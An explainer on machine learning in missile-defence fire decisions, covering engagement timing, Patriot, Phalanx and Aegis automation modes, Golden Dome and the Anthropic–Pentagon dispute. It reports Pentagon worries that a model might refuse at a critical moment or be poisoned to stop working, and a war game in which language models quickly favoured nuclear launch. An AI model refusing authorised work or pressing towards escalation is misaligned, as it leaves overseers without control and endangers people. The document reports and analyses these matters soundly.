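# Machine learning in time-critical military decisions, with missile defence as the main case

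## How a missile engagement is decided, and how much time there is

Missile defence is the detection, tracking and destruction of missiles and rockets in flight. Warships, army units and countries depend on it, and much of the equipment also works against aircraft and drones. A defender may have between half a minute and half an hour from the first sign of an attack to impact. Because time is so short, computers have done a large share of the work since the 1950s, mostly by following rules that engineers and officers wrote in advance. Machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from data instead of following written rules, spread first through military intelligence analysis. It is now a candidate for missile defence too, and Golden Dome, a US programme begun in 2025 to build a layered defence of the country's territory, has made the question of whether to use it pressing.

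Whether machine learning software should have a part in the decision to fire depends a good deal on what someone has to decide, in what order, on what information, and within how many seconds. People tend to argue about the question in more general terms.

### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is the whole process of dealing with one threat, from detecting it to firing at it and checking the result. It has no agreed number of steps. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for naval manuals, groups the work under four headings. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020), a master's project at the US Naval Postgraduate School, counts 17 functions. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Methods for Use in Kill Chain Functions* (Burns, Collier and colleagues, 2021), by another team at the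 same school, models 28. For the decision to fire, nine steps are enough: detect, track, identify, discriminate, assign a weapon, authorise, launch, guide and assess.

A missile is detected when its radar echo, or the heat of its rocket motor, stands out from the background. A processor checks this by comparing each signal with a threshold, and people only choose beforehand where the sensors point and how sensitive they are. Software then joins successive detections into a track and estimates the missile's position, speed and heading, correcting the estimates with each new detection. According to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), the radar of Aegis, the main air defence system on American destroyers, can maintain more than 100 tracks at once, far more than a team could plot by hand.

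Identification is harder, because a radar track does not show whose object it is. That evidence has to come from flight plans and airline routes, reports from other units, the object's own radio emissions, and IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. According to the Navy training text *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, the Ship Self-Defense System on some American ships merges radar detections, intercepted emissions and IFF replies into one composite track. Software can then propose an identity, which an operator may confirm or change. The lack of a correct IFF reply is weak evidence that an object is hostile, since an airliner or a damaged friendly jet may also fail to give one.

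Discrimination means telling a real warhead or missile from decoys, debris and other objects. It barely arises with a single cruise missile flying low over the sea, but it can be the main problem with a long-range ballistic missile, because in space a light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path. Sensors have to measure small differences in shape, temperature and tumbling motion, and software has to interpret them.

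The next step is weapon-target assignment, which means choosing which interceptor (a missile the defender launches) to fire at which threat. This is arithmetic that computers do well, using the predicted impact point, the time left, the number of interceptors remaining and an estimate of which launcher can reach the threat. On Patriot, the US Army's main ground-based system, the software works out which tracks are hostile and in what order to engage them, then presents the result to the crew, according to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*.

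Authorisation is the decision to fire. It depends on all the earlier steps, and also on the rules of engagement (standing orders on when forces may shoot), where friendly aircraft are, and who holds the authority to fire. That person may not be at the launcher. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army for more than 35 years, describes a period when the Air Force kept the authority over every Patriot shot.

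After that, machines take over again. The launcher runs its firing sequence, a computer on the ground or the ship sends course corrections, and on many interceptors a seeker in the nose finds the target in the last part of the flight. A Patriot operator can still abort the interceptor in flight. Finally, the sensors check whether the threat has broken up or is still coming, and a crew or a program decides whether to fire again.

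How much to automate is a separate question for each step. Jones and his co-authors used risk to assign each of their 17 functions a level of automation, from 1, where a person does everything, to 10, where a computer does everything. They put data collection and track updates at level 10. They put target classification at 7, where the computer acts and then informs the operator. They put checking how close friendly forces were at only 3, where the computer offers options and the operator chooses. These ratings are the judgement of four students, not measurements, but the low rating for the friendly-forces check is sensible because a mistake there can kill the defender's own people.

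### How much time each threat leaves

The time available depends on the kind of threat, and nearly as much on when the clock starts.

| Threat | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Sea-skimming missile at 850 m/s, from a ship's radar horizon to the ship | 32 seconds |
| Sea-skimming missile at 300 m/s, from a ship's radar horizon to the ship | 92 seconds |
| Rocket with a range of 10 to 40 km, launch to impact | 45 to 90 seconds |
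| Long-range missile while its motor burns | 3 to 5 minutes |
| Intercontinental missile, launch to impact | 30 minutes |

The figures for sea-skimming missiles come from the curve of the Earth. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a missile a few metres above the water stays hidden until it comes over the horizon. For a radar at height h₁ and a missile at height h₂, both in metres, the greatest distance in kilometres at which the one can detect the other is about

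d = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

Plain geometry would give a factor of 3.57, and the larger number allows for the slight downward bending of radio waves in the atmosphere. For a radar 20 m above the sea and a missile at 5 m, the square roots of the heights are 4.47 and 2.24, which add up to 6.71, so d is about 28 km. A missile flying at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 92 seconds, and one flying at 850 m/s covers it in about 32 seconds.

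Tables of missile speeds and ranges can mislead about how long a ship has to respond, because its radar can't detect a low-flying missile for part of the flight. Jones and colleagues divided range by speed and found flight times of 3.1 minutes for the Russian Kalibr, fired from 50 km, and 4 minutes for the faster Moskit, fired from 250 km. But if both approach at an altitude of 5 m, the ship in the example has about 103 seconds against the Kalibr and only 27 against the Moskit.

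The interceptor's own flight then comes out of what is left. Suppose it averages 1,200 m/s, roughly the speed that Jones and colleagues give for the Navy's Standard Missile 2, and that the ship wants to stop the 850 m/s missile no closer than 5 km. The missile reaches that point about 27 seconds after it crosses the horizon. The interceptor needs 4 seconds to get there, which leaves some 22 seconds for every step from detection to launch. Now suppose the captain wants time to see whether the first shot missed and to fire a second. If the first interception has to happen at 15 km, the interceptor flies for 12.5 seconds and the missile arrives there after 15. The ship must launch within about 2 seconds of first detection. Against the slower missile the same plan leaves nearly 30 seconds. (Both sums ignore the time an interceptor takes to leave its launcher and gather speed, so the real margins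 are thinner.)

A better-placed sensor adds more time than a faster decision could. By the formula, a radar in an aircraft at 9,000 m has a horizon of about 400 km, and the 850 m/s missile takes almost 8 minutes to cover that distance. The missile would be in the radar's line of sight at that range, but the radar might not be able to distinguish so small an object from the waves.

Rockets and ballistic missiles follow an arc, so their flight time is calculated differently. Ignoring air resistance, a projectile fired for greatest range R stays in the air for √(2R/g), where g is the acceleration of gravity. That gives 45 seconds for a rocket with a range of 10 km, 90 seconds for one with a range of 40 km, and about 6 minutes for the Iraqi Al Hussein, with its range of about 650 km. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give a similar 6 to 7 minutes for the Al Hussein, and 3 to 4 minutes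 for the shorter-range Al Samoud. The defender again loses the time the missile spends outside its radar coverage. Jones and colleagues dropped two army radars, with ranges of 10 and 20 km, from their study because either would have left the defender well under a minute.

A long-range missile is easiest to find during its boost phase, the three to five minutes when its motor is burning and it has not yet released any decoys. Forecast International's *The AI Challenge*, a commentary by two industry analysts on Golden Dome, allows about three minutes for both the decision and the interception. Even an interceptor in orbit must cover a long distance in that time, so only a fraction of it is left for the decision. An intercontinental missile that survives the boost phase flies for about thirty minutes in total, mostly in space. During the flight through space, several people have time to confer,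 but they may lack a reliable way to tell the warhead from the objects around it.

Hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound, fall in between. Jones and colleagues estimated that the Chinese DF-17 flies for about 12 minutes over its full range, with 1.5 minutes left when an Aegis radar could first detect it, at 310 km. As a first approximation, they divided that time equally among their 17 functions, which gives each just over 5 seconds. Real functions take unequal amounts of time, and some run side by side. Even so, a person who spends 20 seconds on one function uses up the time allotted to nearly four, which is why they took this as their case for full automation.

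The decision to fire in missile defence takes seconds or minutes, although writers on the subject often claim that it requires "decisions in microseconds". Signal processing and fuzing do run on much shorter timescales. A radar echo from 28 km away returns after about 185 microseconds. An interceptor and its target closing at 1,500 m/s cover a metre and a half in a millisecond, so a fuze that sets off a warhead beside the target has to act within a small part of that time. But even the hardest example above leaves 2 seconds, which is two million microseconds. A program that decided in one microsecond, where an older one took a millisecond, would stop the 850 m/s missile less than a metre further out. The time pressure is mainly on people, who may need several seconds just to read a screen.

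### Written rules and learned models

Software can reach a decision about a track in two ways. Rule-based automation applies conditions and equations that people have written. An invented rule for a warship might classify a track as a hostile missile if it is faster than 250 m/s, lower than 60 m, heading for the ship, and gives no IFF reply. This rule would mistake a friendly jet for a missile if the jet flew towards the ship at 280 m/s and 50 m with a broken transponder, and it would miss a real missile flying at 245 m/s. Both mistakes are serious, but anyone who reads the rule can find the condition that caused them and work out before the next patrol which other tracks it would misclassify.

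A learned model is software whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data. To build a very small one, engineers collect many recorded tracks whose true identity they know, and choose a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. A training program then changes the weights step by step until the formula's outputs match the known answers as closely as it can make them. For tracks that head for the ship without an IFF reply, the result might look like this:

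z = 0.02 × (speed − 250) − 0.05 × (height − 60)

probability of a missile = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The track at 300 m/s and 20 m gives z = 3 and a probability of 0.95. The friendly jet gives z = 1.1 and a probability of 0.75. If the ship fires only above 0.9, it does not fire at the jet. Training on recorded tracks produced the values 0.02 and 0.05 in the formula, and different recordings would have produced different values. But someone had to choose the 0.9 threshold, so the system still applies a written rule to the output of the learned part.

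With two weights, this model is as easy to read as the rule, but larger models are harder to read. A model that works on raw radar returns may have millions of weights arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and no single weight represents speed, height or any other named quantity. Engineers can print out every weight and still be unable to explain why one track scored 0.95 and a similar one 0.40. Opacity is this difficulty in explaining why a learned model gave a particular output, and therefore in predicting its next one. It is different from secrecy, because the owner can inspect the whole model. It is also a matter of degree. A very large set of rules can surprise the people who wrote it, but they can trace a given result, line by line, to a condition that someone wrote.

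Patriot's engagement rules are readable, but Hawley calls them "brittle", meaning that they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The jet with the broken transponder is an example. Learned models can also fail on unfamiliar cases, and their makers will find it harder to predict which ones.

### Automation before machine learning

Missile and air defence was automated early, using rules. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2021) traces the push for automation to the Japanese kamikaze attacks off Okinawa in 1945 and says it grew with the fear of atomic bombers. From the late 1950s, the SAGE network combined reports from radars around the edge of the United States, formed tracks automatically and showed operators which defences could reach them. The operators gave the order to engage. Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that served briefly in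 the 1970s, was much more automated. Once someone gave it a green light, Hawley writes, "The computer fought the air battle." The Navy took the first test model of the Aegis radar to sea in 1973, and the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue* (Watts and Bode 2021) lists 28 air defence systems with automated features, which between them have been in service with at least sixty states.

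The Patriot missile defence system has two engagement modes, which divide the decision to fire differently between the computer and the crew. In semi-automatic mode, the computer prepares the engagement but cannot fire without an operator's approval. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. According to an older U.S. Army manual, identification has a separate setting, automatic or manual, so a crew can let the computer sort friend from foe and still keep the decision to fire.

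These two engagement modes correspond to a distinction that recurs throughout the debate on military AI. With a human in the loop, the system cannot fire until a person approves that engagement. With a human on the loop, it fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If the operator is slow, distracted or unsure, the first system doesn't fire and may miss the chance to engage a real missile, while the second fires anyway and may hit a friendly aircraft or an airliner. Choosing a mode therefore partly means choosing which of these mistakes to risk when there is no time to think.

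The Army first tried to keep people in the loop on Patriot by telling crews not to use automatic mode. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic for this mode was adapted from Safeguard's. Safeguard's rules were meant for nuclear war at the edge of space, but Patriot works lower down, in air full of other traffic. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot faced Iraq's Scud missiles. Hawley is critical of automatic mode, but he accepts that a ballistic missile engagement is too complex and too short for a person to take part in directly. He objects that the mode was nearly all or nothing, with few points at which a crew could influence what the computer did. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, and how far operators can prevent such shots is a separate question.

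Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that gives ships a last defence, also has manual and automatic modes. Crews use automatic mode when they would not have time to deliberate. In the sequence Watts and Bode describe, the search radar picks up the threat at 10 miles, and the software starts a track and gives it a priority. The fire control radar locks on at 5 miles. At about 2 miles the gun opens fire and continues until it has stopped the threat, then turns to the next one. A missile travels from the lock-on point to the firing point in about 16 seconds at 300 m/s, or less than 6 at 850 m/s, and a sailor on the loop has that long to notice a mistake and stop the gun. Other short-range systems are about as quick. The same catalogue gives response times of 5 to 6 seconds for the Dutch Goalkeeper gun and 6 seconds for the Crotale and Rapier missile systems.

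Aegis gives its crew finer control. Operators enter what the Navy calls doctrine statements, which set automatic actions for any target that meets stated conditions. The crew can leave these statements off and approve each shot, or activate one for a single kind of threat and keep the rest under manual control. Watts and Bode report that Aegis can run in automatic mode against cruise missiles. A doctrine statement is the same kind of rule as the one in the invented example above, except that the crew can change it as their situation changes.

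Israel's Iron Dome, which defends towns against short-range rockets, computes where each rocket will land and ignores those heading for open ground. This saves interceptors and removes many launch decisions. Public accounts are less clear about how often its crews approve single launches and how often they let the system fire by itself. They are also unclear about Arrow, Israel's defence against ballistic missiles. Its maker advertises both a man-in-the-loop mode and a fully automatic one, but this is weak evidence of what crews do in war. Early press reports described officers deciding when to fire. Watts and Bode warn that open sources on such features are sometimes vague and even contradictory.

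Official policy has long allowed for a human on the loop in this field. A 2012 U.S. Department of Defense directive let human-supervised autonomous weapons select and engage targets, though not people, to defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The 2023 revision kept such systems exempt from the senior-level review that other autonomous weapons must pass, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The Dutch peace organisation PAX also distinguishes these weapons from others. Its *Increasing Complexity* (2023) names Goalkeeper and Phalanx among the earliest autonomous weapons and adds that they have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns. The on-the-loop arrangement is newer in targeting at large. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting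 Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story of June 2026, describes revised American doctrine that anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Apart from the reference to AI, that phrase also describes how Phalanx has worked for decades.

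## Three views on who or what should decide to fire

Few people object when Phalanx fires by itself at a missile two miles from a ship. The disagreement is over whether to extend that permission to the defence of a whole country, to learned models, and to targets that may have people in them. Officials and contractors who work on Golden Dome want automation to increase as an attack becomes faster and larger. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, considers today's learned models too unreliable to use in fully autonomous weapons, and some missile defence analysts have similar doubts. Human Rights Watch, the Stop Killer Robots campaign and a number of states hold that a person must make the decision to use lethal force, however well a machine performs.

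### More automation as the attack quickens

General Michael Guetlein, who directs Golden Dome, told a conference on 14 September 2026 that its command and control system could keep a human in the loop for everything during peacetime, then shift towards "more and more automation" as an attack speeds up. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), who quote him in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support the programme and agree with him that no human chain of command could act on thousands of tracks in the time a hypersonic attack allows.

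The best-known example comes from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. In a March 2026 podcast, reported by the newspaper The Republic, he imagined that the United States had only 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. Jones and colleagues calculated about the same time for a DF-17 coming into view of an Aegis radar. Michael also said that a human operator "may not be able to discriminate with their own eyes what they're going after". If he is right, asking for the operator's approval delays the shot without adding any knowledge. He called the risk of such a shot low because it would take place in space.

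Michael would automate some things more than others. He said that the military was working out procedures for different levels of autonomy, depending on the risk. His other example was a laser that shoots down drones by itself over a base where soldiers are asleep, and he asked who could oppose that.

The number of missiles may be a stronger argument than their speed against having a person approve every shot. Guetlein (2026), in *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein*, told a Senate subcommittee in April that new missiles are faster, more manoeuvrable and more numerous, and that adversaries are adding decoys and developing missiles with several warheads. Suppose 300 missiles launch at once and their motors burn for three minutes. An officer who needs ten seconds to approve each shot can approve 18 shots in that time. Seventeen officers could cover all 300 missiles if none of them hesitated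 and they could avoid sending two interceptors after one missile and none after another. The interceptors would also need part of the three minutes to reach their targets. Gopalaswamy and Dant expect hundreds of launches in a large attack, with several orbiting interceptors able to reach each missile, and conclude that nobody will have time to decide on every shot.

Golden Dome's planners considered using AI for fire control early on. Defense One (2025) obtained slides from a briefing for companies that included an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept", and reported that AI may allow the system to track far more missiles than is possible today. It is less clear how soon the system will face that many. According to Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome*, Guetlein said that the first stage, due by 2028, would guard against "a coercive decapitation or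 rogue nation attack". The full version is due by 2035. A rogue nation might fire a dozen missiles, and a crew could perhaps approve the intercepts one at a time, so the argument that there would be too many missiles for people to handle applies mainly to the later stage.

Patrick Biltgen, an industry specialist, was blunter than the general. "The human is the weak point in the loop," he said in a SpaceNews article of August 2025, reposted by the blog Space4Peace (2025). He thought "full auto mode" may be necessary in some scenarios, provided it is first properly verified and validated. Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defense for research and engineering, went further in the same month, calling for Golden Dome to have command and control that makes decisions without human input (Sherman, 2025).

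Michael Hiatt, the technology chief of Epirus, a company that works on defences against drones, said that an officer who has few interceptors left when drones arrive in a mass worries mainly about running out. He argues that an officer who trusts a cheap directed-energy weapon to work will fire it in time. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) describes his goal as a system in which people are in the loop at first, later start the loop, and end up outside it. Hiatt would change the level of automation as trust accumulates, so it would tend only to rise, whereas Guetlein would change it with the threat and could presumably lower it again when the threat passes.

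Others on Hiatt's panel pointed out that an enemy may use fast AI systems under much less oversight. Major General Mark Piper of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, wants to replace isolated systems that depend on human-speed decisions with an automated network that responds in milliseconds, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*. That is far quicker than any decision to fire in the examples above needs to be. The question of how much to involve human operators is older than Golden Dome. The Watch's *The future of quicker threat response* (2021) quotes Vice Admiral Jon Hill, then director of the US Missile Defense Agency, as saying that the problem was reaction time, and that the balance lay in "how often do you, and must you, have an operator in the loop".

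Gopalaswamy and Dant support Guetlein's plan but see a gap in it. They compare the plan to a slider and ask who moves it. Somebody has to decide whether the threat has accelerated, and which engagements the system then handles by itself and which it rejects. An adversary might also learn what moves the slider. They see these as questions of authority, which nuclear commanders have faced for 70 years and settled through doctrine and law. They want people to write the rules for Golden Dome in advance and rehearse them.

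### No firing by learned models until someone shows they are reliable

Guetlein's scale runs from less automation to more, and he did not distinguish between written rules and learned models. Other people care more about the kind of software. They may accept a Phalanx that fires on written rules but refuse to let a learned model do the same job, because they doubt that anyone can yet say how often the model will be wrong.

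Forecast International's commentary on Golden Dome argues on technical grounds that learned models belong in modules within a larger system that does not rely on them alone. One such module might give a track a 0.95 probability of being a warhead and pass that figure to an officer or to a written rule. The commentary's reason is that AI works best in "closed" domains, where the available information is all that the model needs and there is room for error. Chess is a closed domain because the board shows everything and a program that loses can play again. Interception from space during the boost phase is an open one, because the defender has incomplete information and so little time that there is almost no room for error. The commentary credits this point to someone in the industry, Ryan Tseng of Shield AI, which makes autonomous military aircraft.

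Anthropic is the most prominent holder of this view, although its concern was not mainly missile defence. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current AI systems are not reliable enough to power robotic weapons without putting troops and civilians at risk. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that he also accepts that the military, not private firms, must make operational decisions. He objects to autonomous weapons because of the present state of the technology, so better evidence could in principle remove his objection.

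Claude is a large language model, very different from the two-weight formula for classifying tracks. It learned mainly from large amounts of text and can do many kinds of task. Anthropic says military users have applied it to intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations since the Pentagon adopted it. Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon has explained in these public exchanges which step of a missile engagement Claude would perform.

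### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was the first major AI company to agree to work on classified US military networks, and in July 2025 it signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Michael took over the Pentagon's AI work the next month and found Anthropic's terms of use too restrictive. In September the Pentagon insisted on having Claude for "all lawful uses". In a later court petition, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic said it had agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

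During the negotiations, Michael asked Amodei whether Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons would make it refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and Claude could stop them. The two sides have given incompatible accounts of the answer. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) dates the exchange to early December 2025. According to people familiar with the administration, Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic in the middle of the attack. People familiar with Anthropic's side told Albergotti that the company had offered to exempt missile defence from the ban. An Anthropic spokesman called the administration's version "patently false" and said that every version of the contract language Anthropic proposed would have let its models support missile defence and similar uses.

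A Washington Post account, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, differs on the date and the missile, placing the meeting in January and making the question about an intercontinental ballistic missile. A defence official summed up Amodei's reply as "You could call us and we'd work it out", and Anthropic again denied it. The alleged answer would be less absurd in this version, because an intercontinental missile's half-hour flight at least leaves time for a telephone call that 90 seconds would not allow.

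These accounts rest on what each side's people told reporters, so they cannot settle what Amodei said. But both sides agree that Anthropic was willing to exempt missile defence. In the March podcast, Michael recalled raising the Chinese hypersonic missile with the company, which answered, "OK, we'll give you an exception for that." He then raised a drone swarm, and it offered an exception for that too.

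Michael complained that exceptions do not work as a method. He said he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years, so he wanted one general permission. A Pentagon official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." Anthropic replied that its two restrictions were narrow and that it had never objected to particular operations.

Both sides also feared that a model would fail at the wrong moment, but in opposite ways. Anthropic's worry about reliability is largely about firing at something that is not a threat. Michael worried that the model would not act at all, which in air defence would mean a missed threat. After the US raid in January 2026 that captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader, Anthropic asked the software company Palantir whether Anthropic's model had played a part, a question Anthropic described as routine. *Top Pentagon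 official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) quotes Michael wondering what would happen if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next fight. Michael also feared that a rogue developer might "poison the model" so that it stopped working for the military.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, and the Pentagon gave Anthropic until that Friday to accept its terms. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude but gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. US forces continued to use Claude in the war with Iran. On 4 March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. This label bars military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, and the government had normally reserved it for firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

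The courts have split over the two designations. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one for violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. On 25 September, a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing functions that the Pentagon considers authorised and necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that they made no legal difference.

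Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, it argued that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the government opposed a rehearing on 18 November. The request was still open on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The litigation is about free speech, procedure and the meaning of "supply chain risk", so its outcome will not show whether Claude is reliable enough to help fire an interceptor.

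The Pentagon has been replacing Claude. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked move to other companies' models. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". According to *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), from the partisan site Freedom Bunker, he also complained that Anthropic forbids "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. The two sides still disagree about what the restrictions are. Those Michael reportedly described are much broader than the two bans in Anthropic's petition, and missile defence depends on battle management software.

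OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has moved towards similar limits. Michael said in March that OpenAI, Google and xAI had accepted "all lawful use". That month Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer, resigned from OpenAI, saying that "lethal autonomy without human authorization" had deserved more deliberation. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in July the company published principles under which its Pentagon contracts bar the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems" or for high-stakes automated decisions. That ban could well cover an interceptor that fires on a model's decision, which Anthropic's offer would apparently have allowed.

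Anthropic is an awkward representative of the view that learned models must first prove reliable, because Amodei told Hegseth in February that the Pentagon could use Claude to automate missile defence. The reported statements include no technical reason why a model too unreliable for other weapons would be reliable enough for that one. The company may have reasoned that an incoming missile has nobody on board, or that even a doubtful attempt to intercept it is better than letting it hit. The two analysts at Forecast International demand reliability in missile defence more strictly than Anthropic does.

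### A person decides, however good the machine

Human Rights Watch set out the third view in *Losing Humanity* (2012), which it wrote with a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School. The report called for a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons, which would choose targets and fire on them without human intervention. The next year, Human Rights Watch helped to launch Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups that includes PAX.

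Like Amodei, the campaigners doubt that machines can tell soldiers from civilians. Their strongest argument, however, would apply even if tests showed a machine making half as many mistakes as a trained crew. They argue that a machine doesn't understand what it means to die and cannot weigh a life, and that a system that picks out a person from sensor readings and kills that person treats a human being as an object.

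They also argue that nobody would be properly held responsible for the mistakes that remained. *Mind the Gap* (Human Rights Watch, 2015) develops this argument. A commander may have had no way to foresee what the weapon would do, the programmers did not intend it, and punishing the machine would make no sense. Better test results would therefore answer Amodei's objection but not this one, because even if the number of errors were halved, each remaining error would raise the same problem.

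Campaigners against autonomous weapons have mostly treated defence against incoming missiles as a separate case. *Losing Humanity* discusses Phalanx and Iron Dome as automatic defences and as a step towards the weapons it proposes to ban. It notes that people have only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan, but it does not call on navies to switch these defences off. Stop Killer Robots has since called for a treaty covering every weapon that selects and engages targets using sensor data. The treaty would ban weapons that target people and weapons that operate without meaningful human control, and would set conditions on the rest. A gun that fires at missiles could stay in service under those conditions.

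The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, made a similar proposal in 2021. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and any whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends human supervision and limits on the types of target, the duration and area of use, and use where civilians are present. A ship's gun that follows written rules should be able to meet these conditions. A learned model with millions of weights might not be predictable enough, even if it fired the same gun at the same missile. Campaigners who have tolerated Phalanx would therefore not necessarily accept a version that uses machine learning.

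The moral objection does not apply to every target, either. An incoming missile carries no one, so destroying it raises the objection only if debris or a stray interceptor may kill somebody. Destroying a crewed aircraft raises it fully. Patriot can engage both, and its operators may not know which one a track represents.

Several states share the campaigners' general position. Pakistan called for a ban in 2013, and in 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a treaty to ensure meaningful human control over the critical functions of weapons. Human Rights Watch counted 30 countries in favour of a ban in 2020. The United States was not among them, but it takes a comparable position on nuclear weapons. A senior defence official told the Washington Post that a human remains in the loop on "all decisions on whether to employ nuclear weapons". That pledge doesn't cover American missile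 defences, because their interceptors carry no nuclear warheads. Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, doubts that having a person present is enough, and asks how far AI will influence that person's decision. In a recent nuclear war game at King's College London, many leading language models quickly favoured launching.

### Five questions on which the views part

Part of this disagreement is about values, and experiments cannot resolve that part. But each side also relies on factual claims, which depend on the answers to five questions.

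Michael's 90 seconds are a reason to use a learned model only if the crew or the older software takes up that time, rather than the interceptor's flight.

Michael and Amodei assess the consequences of a mistake differently. Michael compares a shot in space, which he thinks is nearly harmless, with a missile that gets through. Amodei compares a weapon that waits with one that kills the wrong people. They could both be right, but about different targets and different parts of the sky.

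Biltgen, an advocate of automation, and Amodei, a critic, agree more than they appear to about whether such a model can be tested well enough. Biltgen would require verification and validation before "full auto mode", and Amodei would require reliability. In the remarks reporters have quoted, neither specifies how many trials would be enough, or against what kind of attack.

Biltgen thinks the human operator is the weak point in preventing wrong shots, while Human Rights Watch considers the operator indispensable. If operators under pressure approve nearly every recommendation, requiring their approval protects people less than intended, but removing operators will lead to more deaths if they regularly catch the machine's errors.

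The last question is whether a person can exercise judgement in advance. For example, an officer might decide in the afternoon to let a system fire by itself that night at anything above a certain speed inside a certain area. Gopalaswamy and Dant would count such a rule as a human decision if it were well rehearsed. Campaigners for human control would ask whether the officer could foresee what the system would fire at, and whether anyone could still stop it.

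## Why intelligence analysis took up machine learning before missile defence

A general reluctance to let computers fire does not explain why missile defence was late to adopt learned models. Phalanx and Patriot could fire by themselves decades before the Pentagon founded Project Maven, its best-known machine learning programme, in 2017.

The delay is hard to measure because much of the software is classified and outsiders can't count the learned models inside it. Companies also use the term "AI" loosely. Defense One's *Navy expands use of AI for target spotting, tracking* (2025) describes Iris, a program from Rebellion Defense that helps sailors spot and track objects, predict their movements and assign weapons. It runs on top of Aegis and the Ship Self-Defense System, and the company planned to test prototypes on two ships in 2026. Rebellion's chief executive, Ben FitzGerald, gave examples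 of what Iris should flag, such as a slow object smaller than a passenger jet that identifies itself as an airliner, or a ship travelling at 95% of its top speed. An engineer could write ordinary rules to flag both, so these examples don't show how much of Iris is learned.

Lockheed Martin, which makes Aegis, claims in *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats and More* (2026) that the system now has built-in machine learning that improves how it detects threats, tracks them and chooses weapons. Crews send mission data ashore, where specialists use it to produce new model weights that help the ship's radar better distinguish threats from other tracks. If this is accurate, some warships already use learned models in the identification step. But the article is promotional. Lockheed Martin gives no error rates or number of ships, and does not say whether a model's output can trigger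 a doctrine statement that fires automatically. On the public evidence, analysts were using learned models in operations by about 2022, while missile defence crews were only starting to use them several years later.

### What the Maven Smart System does

Palantir builds the Maven Smart System, the main software to come out of Project Maven. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how the system puts drone video, satellite images, radar data, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In 2024, the system drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East.

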